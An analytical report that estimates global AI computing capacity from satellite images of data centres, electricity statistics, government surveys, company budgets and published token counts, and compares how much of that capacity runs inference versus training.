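On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put a Stargate campus at 0.6 GW of facility power and 500,000 H100e. This estimate counted four buildings as running by March, at 147 MW each, or about 590 MW in total. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in an image from 24 March, and Building 4 was due by then according to a regulatory filing. But on 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which corresponds to only two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its estimate the next day.

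The analysts estimated the buildings' size correctly but overestimated the running capacity by a factor of two, because a building can look finished from above for months before its chips are working. In the March image, fewer cars were parked beside the two new buildings than beside the first two, which was a clue that the new ones were not yet fully running.

The latest total has a similar weakness. In late July, buildings 5 to 8 had roofs but were still being fitted out. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI assumes they took as long to finish as Building 3 did from a similar stage. If those two are late, the campus has 764,000 H100e running instead of just over a million.

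### Colossus and Project Rainier

SpaceX's share filing allows a better test of the method at Colossus 2. The company listed about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets the 210 MW as server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. An image from the previous month showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. The filing implied 946 MW of IT power by June 2026, when the visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. These estimates from visible equipment are 5–10% below the one based on the company's figures, well within the usual error.

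Official records of equipment can lag behind satellite images. Environmental groups that sued over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, believed there were 33, and the state regulator later confirmed 46 temporary ones. Cleanview, a data company, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026. The counts may differ partly because they were made on different dates and included different turbines.

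Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, part of Project Rainier, is harder to measure because it cools its chips with outside air and has no external cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) relies on roofs and generators instead, and uses the rule of thumb that a building starts running about five months after its roof is complete. The best evidence on the number of chips came from the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That figure was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI already considered operational.

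New Carlisle is also only part of Rainier. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that the project was spread across three states. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) lists the Mississippi campus, with 214,000 H100e, as a likely part of Rainier, but marks Anthropic's use of it as speculative.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Analysts have less information about data centres in China, where companies disclose less about their chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

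The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings had few cooling towers and so were unlikely to house powerful AI chips. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Signs that three of the four were operating included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans.

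Cooling capacity sets only an upper limit if some racks are empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which leaves 170 MW for the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips the buildings held from estimates of Huawei's sales four months before each one opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100 equivalents (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000).

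The 7% figure compares Horinger's estimated capacity with 1,112,000 H100e at Colossus 2. Given the uncertainty about Horinger alone, the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the central figure to 5.5%. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Cottier and Bye thought two others probably matched or slightly exceeded it.

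| Site | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW | Best evidence on the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 | SpaceX's share filing |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 | Amazon's statement |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | Crusoe's disclosure |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 812 | Elon Musk's posts |
| Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | Huawei's estimated sales |

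A megawatt at Abilene supports 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. Guessing the wrong chips could therefore cause a larger error than the cooling model usually does, even if an analyst knew the site's power exactly.

### Adding up the known sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) contains the first large public list of AI sites. It covers over 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, drawn mostly from company announcements, existing rankings and automated searches of more than 20,000 web pages. To qualify, a system had to consist of AI chips on one campus and, when it started running, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s.

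The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from less than 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned about 15%. Mixed public and private ownership made up the rest.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had captured only 10–20% of the capacity that met their definition. They compared their chip counts with estimates of total production and found large differences in coverage:

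- Nvidia H100s and H200s: 20–37%
- AMD MI300s: 18%
- Google TPUs: less than 4%
- Nvidia H20s, made for China: none of about a million

The dataset covered 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's, and Google, the largest owner of AI chips, hardly appears in it. It is therefore unreliable for individual owners. Its estimate of the private sector's share is more reliable. If anything, that share is probably too low, because governments publicise their systems more than companies do.

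Pilz and colleagues found that their dataset covered 10–20% of China's capacity, the same range as its coverage worldwide, which suggests that the split between countries isn't badly skewed. But they measured national shares in 16-bit performance, which favours China. The United States had 850,000 H100 equivalents and China had 110,000, so by that measure China's share was closer to a tenth.

Epoch AI's newer tracker covers far more, an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its 99 sites had 15.7 GW of IT power. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated coverage at 44% with 86 sites. The 13 additional sites raised coverage by only two percentage points, partly because the world's capacity was also growing.

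The 46% roughly agrees with the count from chip sales. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, close to the average for the five sites in the table, the tracked sites would hold 15.7 million H100e. If that is 46% of the total, about 34 million would be running worldwide. Sellers had delivered roughly 42 million by the end of September, so the two totals are consistent if chips take about five months to come online, which is towards the long end of the range of one to two quarters.

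### The sites that are missing

The tracker is designed to find large, new sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, enough for about 68,000 H100s. The threshold is lower outside the United States, but most of the sites are American. With some exceptions, the tracker also leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, though their owners may have since filled them with new chips.

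Five sites account for 28% of the tracked power, and the other 94 average 120 MW. If the missing 54% of capacity were equally efficient, it would use about 18 GW. That could be about 370 sites of 50 MW each, or fewer if some of the untracked sites are large. A regulator would find a list that long much harder to compile than the current one, and even harder to keep up to date.

These counts are more likely to miss inference capacity than training capacity. A large training run needs thousands of closely linked chips, which favours big campuses. A single server with eight H100s can hold a 70 GB model several times over, so a company can serve users from many separate buildings. The 1% rule that Pilz and colleagues used also tends to exclude inference capacity, because they wanted systems that could train large models. Measured against today's Colossus 2, the rule would exclude a new cluster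 of 14,000 H100e, however many users that cluster served. The missing H20s matter too, because an H20 can match an H100 on some inference work with only a seventh of its arithmetic speed, as Pilz and colleagues noted.

AI capacity is easy to miss in buildings that also do ordinary computing, whatever their size. The estimate excluded the northern zone at Horinger because it had little cooling, but a few racks of AI chips there would not have changed how it looked from above. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside. Companies also tend to announce when they fill a whole campus for one customer, but a landlord with dozens of tenants may not know which of them run AI.

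Other researchers can't easily fill these gaps by repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but sells its model to companies.

### Users and workloads

Imagery is good evidence of a site's existence, construction progress and rough power capacity. It can sometimes also reveal a change in operation. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lowered that site's estimated capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, after SpaceX removed some chillers, and restored it in November, when a new substation was due to supply power.

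A change of user does not show up in imagery. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic took over Colossus 1 around 1 June 2026, but an image from 15 June showed no major change since February apart from some solar panels. An analyst relying on imagery alone would still have attributed the computing to SpaceX, and would not have known whether the chips were training models or answering users.

Satellite images could help a regulator check whether a company had left a large campus out of its reports. The regulator would need the companies' own records to learn who was using the chips and how many were running inference.

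## Working back from electricity use

Every data centre uses electricity, including the small and mixed-use ones that satellite trackers tend to miss. A reliable electricity total would therefore limit how much AI capacity could be going uncounted. But the best-known totals are themselves estimates. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, both calculate electricity use from the number of servers that companies have bought:

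electricity = servers installed × average power per server × 8,760 hours × average PUE

An analyst with a metered total could work in the other direction:

H100e = AI electricity ÷ (8,760 hours × average PUE × load) × H100e per megawatt of IT power

Load is the average power that the computing equipment draws, divided by its maximum.

### From shipments to electricity

Berkeley Lab's latest estimate comes from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They start with shipment data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia, add each year's new servers to the stock, and remove servers with AI chips after five years. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips counts as 18 servers. By this count, the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, 4.2 million of them with AI chips.

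The next step is to estimate how much power each server draws over a year:

average power = (operating power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They set utilisation at 80% for training. For inference, they assume it rises gradually to 20% by 2030, because operators need enough servers for peak demand and many of those servers are little used at other times. The team's previous report had assumed 40% for inference. Several industry experts told them this was too high, but nobody had measurements to confirm the lower figure.

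These assumptions imply a fairly low load. Smith and colleagues weight training at 35% and inference at 65% for 2024. If inference utilisation was about 16% that year, average utilisation was 39%, and the load was at most 51%:

39% + (20% × 61%) = 51%

The model's actual figure is lower because a busy server draws somewhat less than its rated power. The same calculation gives 63% with the old assumption of 40% for inference, so this one change reduces the electricity attributed to the same servers by about a fifth.

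The model estimates that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects growth of 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh. The estimates for earlier years are slightly lower than before, mainly because IDC lowered its count of GPU shipments. Berkeley Lab (2025) estimated 176 TWh for 2023, while the new growth rate implies about 168 TWh.

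The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated 485 TWh for 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030. AI-focused data centres account for about 465 TWh of that projection, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *IEA*. The IEA's most recent outlook projects roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

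| | IEA, world | Berkeley Lab, United States |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2024 | 415 TWh | 192 TWh |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | about 234 TWh |
| All data centres, 2030 | 950 to 1,000 TWh | 649 TWh (521 to 843) |
| AI part, 2030 | about 465 TWh | about 357 TWh |
| What counts as AI | Entire AI-focused data centres | AI servers, without their cooling |

The IEA says that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 and will use three times as much by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, adds that conventional data centres will grow by 40% over the same five years. Together with the totals for 2025 and 2030, this is enough to estimate the AI part in 2025. If AI-focused sites used A TWh in 2025, then:

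3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives A = 169, or about 170 TWh in 2025. The growth rates look rounded, so anything from 150 to 195 TWh would fit, including the 155 TWh that comes from dividing the 465 TWh for 2030 by three. The calculations below use 170 TWh. Using 155 TWh would lower the resulting chip counts by about 9%.

The IEA and Berkeley Lab define AI electricity use differently. The IEA's 170 TWh includes the cooling, storage and ordinary servers at AI-focused sites, but leaves out AI servers in other buildings. Berkeley Lab counts AI servers wherever they are, including some that have only ordinary processors but are set up for AI. A server with eight H100s in a bank's data centre would be in Berkeley Lab's AI figure but not the IEA's.

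### How independent the estimates are

The IEA and Berkeley Lab have similar estimates of US data center consumption in 2024. The IEA expected consumption to grow by 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024, compared with Berkeley Lab's 192. This agreement is weak confirmation, because Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the IEA's model as an extension of Berkeley Lab's method to the whole world.

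Smith and colleagues put US data center consumption in 2030 at 649 TWh, about 50% more than the roughly 430 TWh in the IEA's 2025 report, and attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments. Shipments are hard to forecast, even for experts. IDC's recent forecasts for AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than its earlier ones, although it has raised its revenue forecasts because each chip is becoming more powerful and more expensive.

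An error in Nvidia's reported revenue could affect both the electricity estimates and the chip count, because IDC and Omdia estimate shipments partly by dividing revenue by average prices, much as Epoch AI does.

The shipment data don't match Epoch AI's count very closely either. IDC's figures imply about 5.1 million GPUs in 2024, mostly H100s and H200s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s worldwide that year, so the two figures are consistent only if nearly all of those chips went to the United States. Berkeley Lab assigns all worldwide shipments of custom chips, such as TPUs, to the United States because it has no data on how many are elsewhere. The resulting U.S. count must be somewhat too high, since Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan, among other places.

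### What governments collect

Measured data would avoid these problems, but the United States has no comprehensive source of it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began three voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). It asked each company about at least one site, so the surveys would have left out many sites even if every company had responded.

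*EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) describes EIA's 27 November proposal for a national survey of data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. EIA expects 1,400 respondents and plans to run the survey in 2027, collecting data for the previous year. It would publish only aggregate results. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots and no list of questions for the national survey, so it isn't clear whether EIA will ask about AI chips.

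The proposed US survey of data centre electricity use would cover facilities above 1 MW, and 1 MW of IT power is enough for about 680 H100s. The survey would reach much smaller sites than Epoch AI's tracker, which starts at roughly 100 MW, but it would still miss a company with a few racks in an office building. The proposed definition counts a campus whose buildings share power and cooling as a data centre, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

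How many companies respond will probably depend on whether they have to. EIA's head told two senators that the agency planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), but the November notice does not say that its survey is mandatory. Fewer than a third of companies answered a Texas agency's survey about data centres' water use (Martinez, 2026). Even a mandatory survey can fail. In 2024 EIA used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two of them sued, Kearney reported for Reuters.

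Other US data will come from power suppliers. 商傳媒 reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey. Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for a register of large loads, in which utilities would list customers that use 50 MW or more. That threshold corresponds to about 34,000 H100s, so the register would be more useful for finding large campuses than for counting small ones.

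The European Union already requires data centres to report their energy use if they have at least 500 kW of installed IT power, half the threshold EIA proposes. China's industry ministry publishes a national total for AI computing in operations per second, which avoids the conversion from electricity. Expressing this total in H100e requires knowing the precision it assumes, because an H100 performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8.

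### Checking the chip count against electricity

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by then, equivalent to just over 15 million H100s, would draw more than 10 GW before any overheads for servers and data centres. Epoch AI explains elsewhere that its power figures use each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it can draw continuously. The Decoder reported the 10 GW as what the hardware "collectively requires", but the total with overheads is about twice that.

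Doubling the chips' rated power to cover the whole data centre gives 20 GW, and running at 20 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 175 TWh.

The factor of two may be a little low. OpenAI's computing capacity averaged about 890 H100e per megawatt of IT power at the end of 2025. At that rate, 15 million H100e need about 17 GW of IT power, or 20 to 24 GW for entire data centers at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The table shows how much electricity the same chips would use in a year at both ends of this range.

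| Load | Site draws 2.0 times chip power | Site draws 2.4 times chip power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 175 TWh | 210 TWh |
| 80% | 140 TWh | 168 TWh |
| 60% | 105 TWh | 126 TWh |
| 50% | 88 TWh | 105 TWh |
| 40% | 70 TWh | 84 TWh |

Loads of 40% to 70% seem most realistic. Berkeley Lab's assumptions give at most 51%. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers in commercial AI data centres might draw 50% of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. That would raise the load to about 69%. A hardware architect at a large chip company supported the original idle figure of 20%, but could not say how customers run the machines.

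The full-load figure of 175 TWh is close to the IEA's 170 TWh mostly by coincidence, because the chips didn't run at full load and most of them weren't running for all of 2025. If chips took one quarter to install, running capacity grew from about 5 million H100e at the start of the year to 16 million at the end, and averaged roughly 9.5 million. That is 63% of the 15 million used for the 10 GW figure. Older chips use more power per H100e, so the share of power was probably closer to two-thirds. The chips in Epoch AI's count would then have used about 60 to 70 TWh in 2025 at half load, and 115 to 140 TWh even at full load.

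So the IEA's figure for AI is probably more than twice what the chip count implies. Much of the gap is likely to be equipment that Epoch AI doesn't count, such as ordinary servers, storage, and AI chips from before 2022. Growth rates support this explanation. The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and if all the new chips had been B300s, which need about 60% as much power per H100e as H100s do, power use would have risen about 2.2-fold. The IEA's figure for AI-focused sites rose only 1.5-fold, which is consistent with it including a lot of older or slower-growing equipment. The IEA may also have assumed a higher load, or Epoch AI may have missed some chips, but missing enough chips to explain the whole gap would be hard to reconcile with sellers' revenue.

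### From electricity to chips

An electricity total such as the IEA's gives little information about the number of chips. Spread over a year, the IEA's 170 TWh is an average of 19.4 GW. Dividing by 1.145, Berkeley Lab's average PUE for US facilities with AI equipment in 2024, leaves 16.9 GW for computing. The columns below use the efficiencies of Huawei's Horinger campus, a fleet of H100s, and OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025.

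| Load | 476 H100e per MW (Horinger) | 680 H100e per MW (H100s) | 890 H100e per MW (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 million | 12 million | 15 million |
| 80% | 10 million | 14 million | 19 million |
| 50% | 16 million | 23 million | 30 million |

The same electricity could power from 8 million to 30 million H100e. Halving the assumed load doubles the estimate, and chip efficiency changes it by a factor of almost two. Cooling matters less, as using 1.45, the average PUE for all US data centres in 2024, would lower every figure in the table by 21%.

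Efficiency also makes electricity forecasts a poor guide to future computing capacity. IDC told Smith and colleagues that it forecasts future high-end GPUs as though they were B300s, because power use depends mainly on silicon area. This is reasonable for forecasting electricity use, but later chips will probably do more computing with the same power. Converting the 2030 forecast to computing capacity at a B300's efficiency would therefore give too low a figure.

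Total data centre electricity use sets a loose but useful upper limit on the number of AI chips. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. The AI chips in Epoch AI's count would have used at most about 140 TWh of that, assuming they ran at full load. If AI chips had used all 485 TWh, there could have been about 3.5 times as many as Epoch AI counted at full load, or about seven times as many at half load. The electricity data therefore rule out an enormous hidden stock of running AI chips, but not one as large as the known stock.

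### Why grid connections overstate capacity

Requests for grid connections far overstate computing capacity, although they are easier to find than metered use and analysts sometimes treat them as a measure of it. Each request covers the power a data centre's computers and cooling need at peak, plus a margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only about 50% of their connection capacity on average, because of backup requirements and maintenance. They forecast that these data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW, which they calculate would need 148 GW of connections.

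New sites are often further below their limit. The IEA notes that operators tend to request oversized connections and then fill the buildings gradually. Many proposed projects will never be built. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Mistakenly treating that 50 GW as installed IT power and applying OpenAI's 890 H100e per megawatt would give the UK about 44 million H100e, more than the roughly 42 million that sellers had delivered worldwide by September 2026.

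Grid records can miss power that data centres generate themselves. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Announced capacity is also unreliable. Kauf shows 47 GW of such US projects in the pipeline, but the IEA found through satellite tracking that only around a fifth had started clearing land or building. Even at a finished site, generating capacity overstates computing capacity, because a reliable supply from on-site gas requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses.

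### Inference and training on the same meter

An electricity meter cannot show whether chips are training models or serving users. Berkeley Lab's model takes the split between the two as an input, which the lab bases on information from Omdia. The split affects the electricity total only because the lab assumes that training keeps chips busier than serving users does.

If operating power equals rated power, Berkeley Lab's assumptions for 2030 imply that a training server draws 84% of its rated power on average and an inference server draws 36%. A site whose servers draw an average of 42 MW could therefore have servers rated at 50 MW in total, all training models, or at 117 MW, all serving users. Judging from electricity use alone, its inference capacity could be anywhere from zero to 117 MW.

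Knowing the site's capacity, for example from satellite images, helps less than one might expect. Suppose the servers at a site draw 60% of their rated power on average. With the figures above, half of the capacity is training and half is inference:

(50% × 84%) + (50% × 36%) = 60%

But if idle servers draw 50% of their rated power, as some of the industry experts suggested, an inference server at 20% utilisation also averages 60%:

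20% + (50% × 80%) = 60%

The same reading would then fit a site that runs only inference. Measuring idle power at real data centres would narrow the possibilities, and so would hourly records of power use, since demand from users varies over the day. Annual totals contain neither, so separating inference from training depends on evidence about what the chips are doing.

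## How much of the capacity runs inference

Analysts can roughly separate inference from training using company budgets or token counts. A developer's accounts show how much of its computing budget went to serving users. Token counts show how much text its models processed, which can be converted into a number of chips. Based on budgets, inference accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of computing at the largest developers. Estimates from token counts are usually much lower, partly because they leave out the equipment that operators keep ready for busy periods.

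### OpenAI's budget

OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Inference was 31% of the total. The research figure spreads a cost over several years, so OpenAI probably spent more than $1 billion on research computing that year. Inference was 26% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024.

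Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the year's inference cost at $8.4 billion, or 52% of OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. Another Epoch AI analysis puts inference cost at about $4 billion from August to December. If total spending grew smoothly, OpenAI spent about $8.4 billion on computing in those months, which would make inference 48% of the total. These figures may all come from the same few press reports, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

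OpenAI's audited accounts suggest a lower share. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. If both payments were for computing, inference was 36% of the total. The cost-of-revenue payment may also include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's $13.07 billion revenue. If that share was 20%, or $2.6 billion, $3.4 billion would be left for inference.

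| Evidence | Inference | Total | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, press reports | $1.8 billion | $5.8–6.8 billion | 26–31% |
| 2025, press reports | $8.4 billion | $16.3 billion | 52% |
| 2025, payments to Microsoft | $6.05 billion | $16.6 billion | 36% |
| 2025, the same without a revenue share | $3.4 billion | $14.0 billion | 24% |
| 2026, projections | $14.1 billion | $50 billion | 28% |

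The $8.4 billion figure also exceeds OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue, which was $7.5 billion. Either OpenAI booked some serving costs elsewhere, for example by putting the cost of free users under sales and marketing, or the figure is too high. The payments to Microsoft leave out what OpenAI paid Oracle, CoreWeave and other suppliers. A range of 25% to 50% seems fair for inference's share of capacity in 2025.

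The accounts don't show a rapid shift towards inference either. Cost of revenue rose 2.8-fold between 2024 and 2025, which TechSpot attributed mainly to inference, but research and development spending rose almost as fast, at 2.5-fold. The 28% for 2026 is Sacra's inference projection divided by the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on computing. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, but they give no sign that inference is coming to dominate OpenAI's budget.

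All of these shares leave out the inference-only chips that serve OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Including Epoch AI's high estimate for them, 435,000 H100e, would raise a 50% share to 60% and a 25% share to 40%.

### Anthropic's budget

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which makes inference 40% of the total. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, treating the remaining 60% of revenue as spending on inference computing. If the cost of sales included anything else, the true share was lower.

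The same breakdown covers two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using figures from their share listing documents. Inference made up 21% of MiniMax's computing costs in the first three quarters of 2025, but only 5% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year. Both companies spent far more on research than they earned in revenue, which is probably common among smaller developers.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing gives a better figure for 2026. Downing reported that less than a third of the company's first-half computing spending went to serving customers. That is less than $3.0 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, or no more than 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

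The table below uses this to show how much the share could have changed from quarter to quarter. The revenue and expenses come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile based on the filing. The last two columns assume that serving customers cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue in every quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing expense | Cost of serving customers | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
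| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.9 billion | 26% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.1 billion | 38% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |

The third quarter is the least certain because Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing. If it bought most of that to keep up with customer demand, inference could have taken more than half of the bill. If it used the extra chips for research, 31% may be about right.

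Investors can't tell from Anthropic's filing how much of its computing capacity runs inference. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that the filing does not disclose how much of the company's contracted capacity is in use. It also gives no token volumes or costs per token. Dividing revenue by total computing expense doesn't help, because that expense also covers research.

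Inference's share of spending can also differ slightly from its share of capacity. Suppose inference takes 33% of a budget but runs on chips that cost 20% more per H100e-hour than research chips, perhaps because the company rented them at short notice. Inference then accounts for only 29% of the capacity. This difference matters less than the uncertainty about what each budget line contains.

### Google and Meta

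Google expected its cloud business's share of its machine-learning computing to rise from about half in 2025 to just over half in 2026. Epoch AI notes that Google did not say whether it was measuring power, money or computing speed. The cloud share also doesn't show how much of the computing is inference, because it includes both businesses' use of Gemini, which is inference, and chips rented by customers such as Anthropic, who can use them to train models.

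Subtracting Google DeepMind's research computing from Google's total gives a rough upper limit on Google's inference. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, about half of it on things other than chips and cloud computing. Epoch AI infers from this comparison, with little confidence, that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research and development at the end of 2025. That is 29% of the 3.4 million Google had running. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of Google's computing.

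Inference could then be at most 60% to 71% of Google's capacity. The actual share must be lower, because cloud customers and Google's advertising and search teams also train models. The 40% estimate may also be too high, because that share and the computing for Gemini's consumer products would together use most of the half that doesn't serve the cloud, leaving little for advertising and search.

Epoch AI estimates that recommendation systems used roughly half of Meta's AI computing in 2025, based on podcast remarks that put the share at 50–60%. Recommendation is inference, just as answering a question is. When someone opens Instagram, a trained model scores and ranks the posts and advertisements it could show. Meta says its systems make trillions of recommendations a day.

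Some of this half must go to training the recommendation models, which Meta has described training on "thousands" of GPUs. A run on 10,000 H100s would occupy little more than 1% of the roughly 830,000 H100e that Meta's recommendation systems had at the end of 2025. Meta probably trains many versions at once, but most of these chips seem likely to serve users.

Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. This doesn't mean that most of its AI spending would go to recommendation, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% to the core business. If the 30% that isn't AI all falls within the core business, recommendation gets the remaining 21% of total spending, or 30% of AI spending.

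### Converting tokens to chips

Some companies publish the number of tokens their models process. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the chips needed are:

H100e = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ (1,979 trillion × utilisation)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so using the total, such as the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would greatly overestimate the number of chips. Utilisation here means the number of operations the chips perform over the period, divided by the most they could perform in that time.

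A quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month is 386 million per second. With 50 billion active parameters and 10% utilisation, that requires:

386 million × 100 billion ÷ (1,979 trillion × 10%) = 195,000 H100e

Neither assumption is well established, because the leading US developers don't publish the size of their models or how efficiently they run them. The table varies each assumption over a tenfold range.

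| Utilisation | 15 billion active parameters | 50 billion | 150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19,500 H100e | 65,000 H100e | 195,000 H100e |
| 10% | 58,500 H100e | 195,000 H100e | 585,000 H100e |
| 3% | 195,000 H100e | 650,000 H100e | 1,950,000 H100e |

Processing the same quadrillion tokens could take from about 20,000 to 2 million H100e. A tenth of Colossus 1 would be enough at the low end, while the high end is more computing capacity than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

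The best evidence on utilisation suggests that 10% may be too high. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15–35% for the main stage of training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. Those percentages are shares of a chip's 16-bit speed. As a share of the 8-bit speed that defines an H100e, 5–20% becomes 2.5–10%.

Idle time lowers the average further. Berkeley Lab's 20% utilisation for inference servers is the share of time they are busy, not how close they run to peak speed. If a server is busy 20% of the time and reaches 30% of its peak while busy, it averages 6% of its peak. A quadrillion tokens a month would then need 325,000 H100e instead of 195,000.

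### What the published token counts imply

Companies and governments have published several token counts for 2025 that can be compared with that year's capacity estimates. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. China's National Data Administration put national use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025. OpenAI said in October that its API, the service through which developers use its models, handled 6 billion tokens a minute. The last column uses 50 billion active parameters and 10% utilisation.

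| Source of the count | Tokens per month | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.3 quadrillion | 253,000 |
| China | 0.9 quadrillion | 175,000 |
| OpenAI's API | 0.26 quadrillion | 51,000 |

Together these come to about 480,000 H100e, or 3% of the 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025. Google would need 7% of its running chips to process its tokens. Even with the least favourable assumptions in the earlier table, all three together would need 4.8 million H100e, or 30% of the worldwide total.

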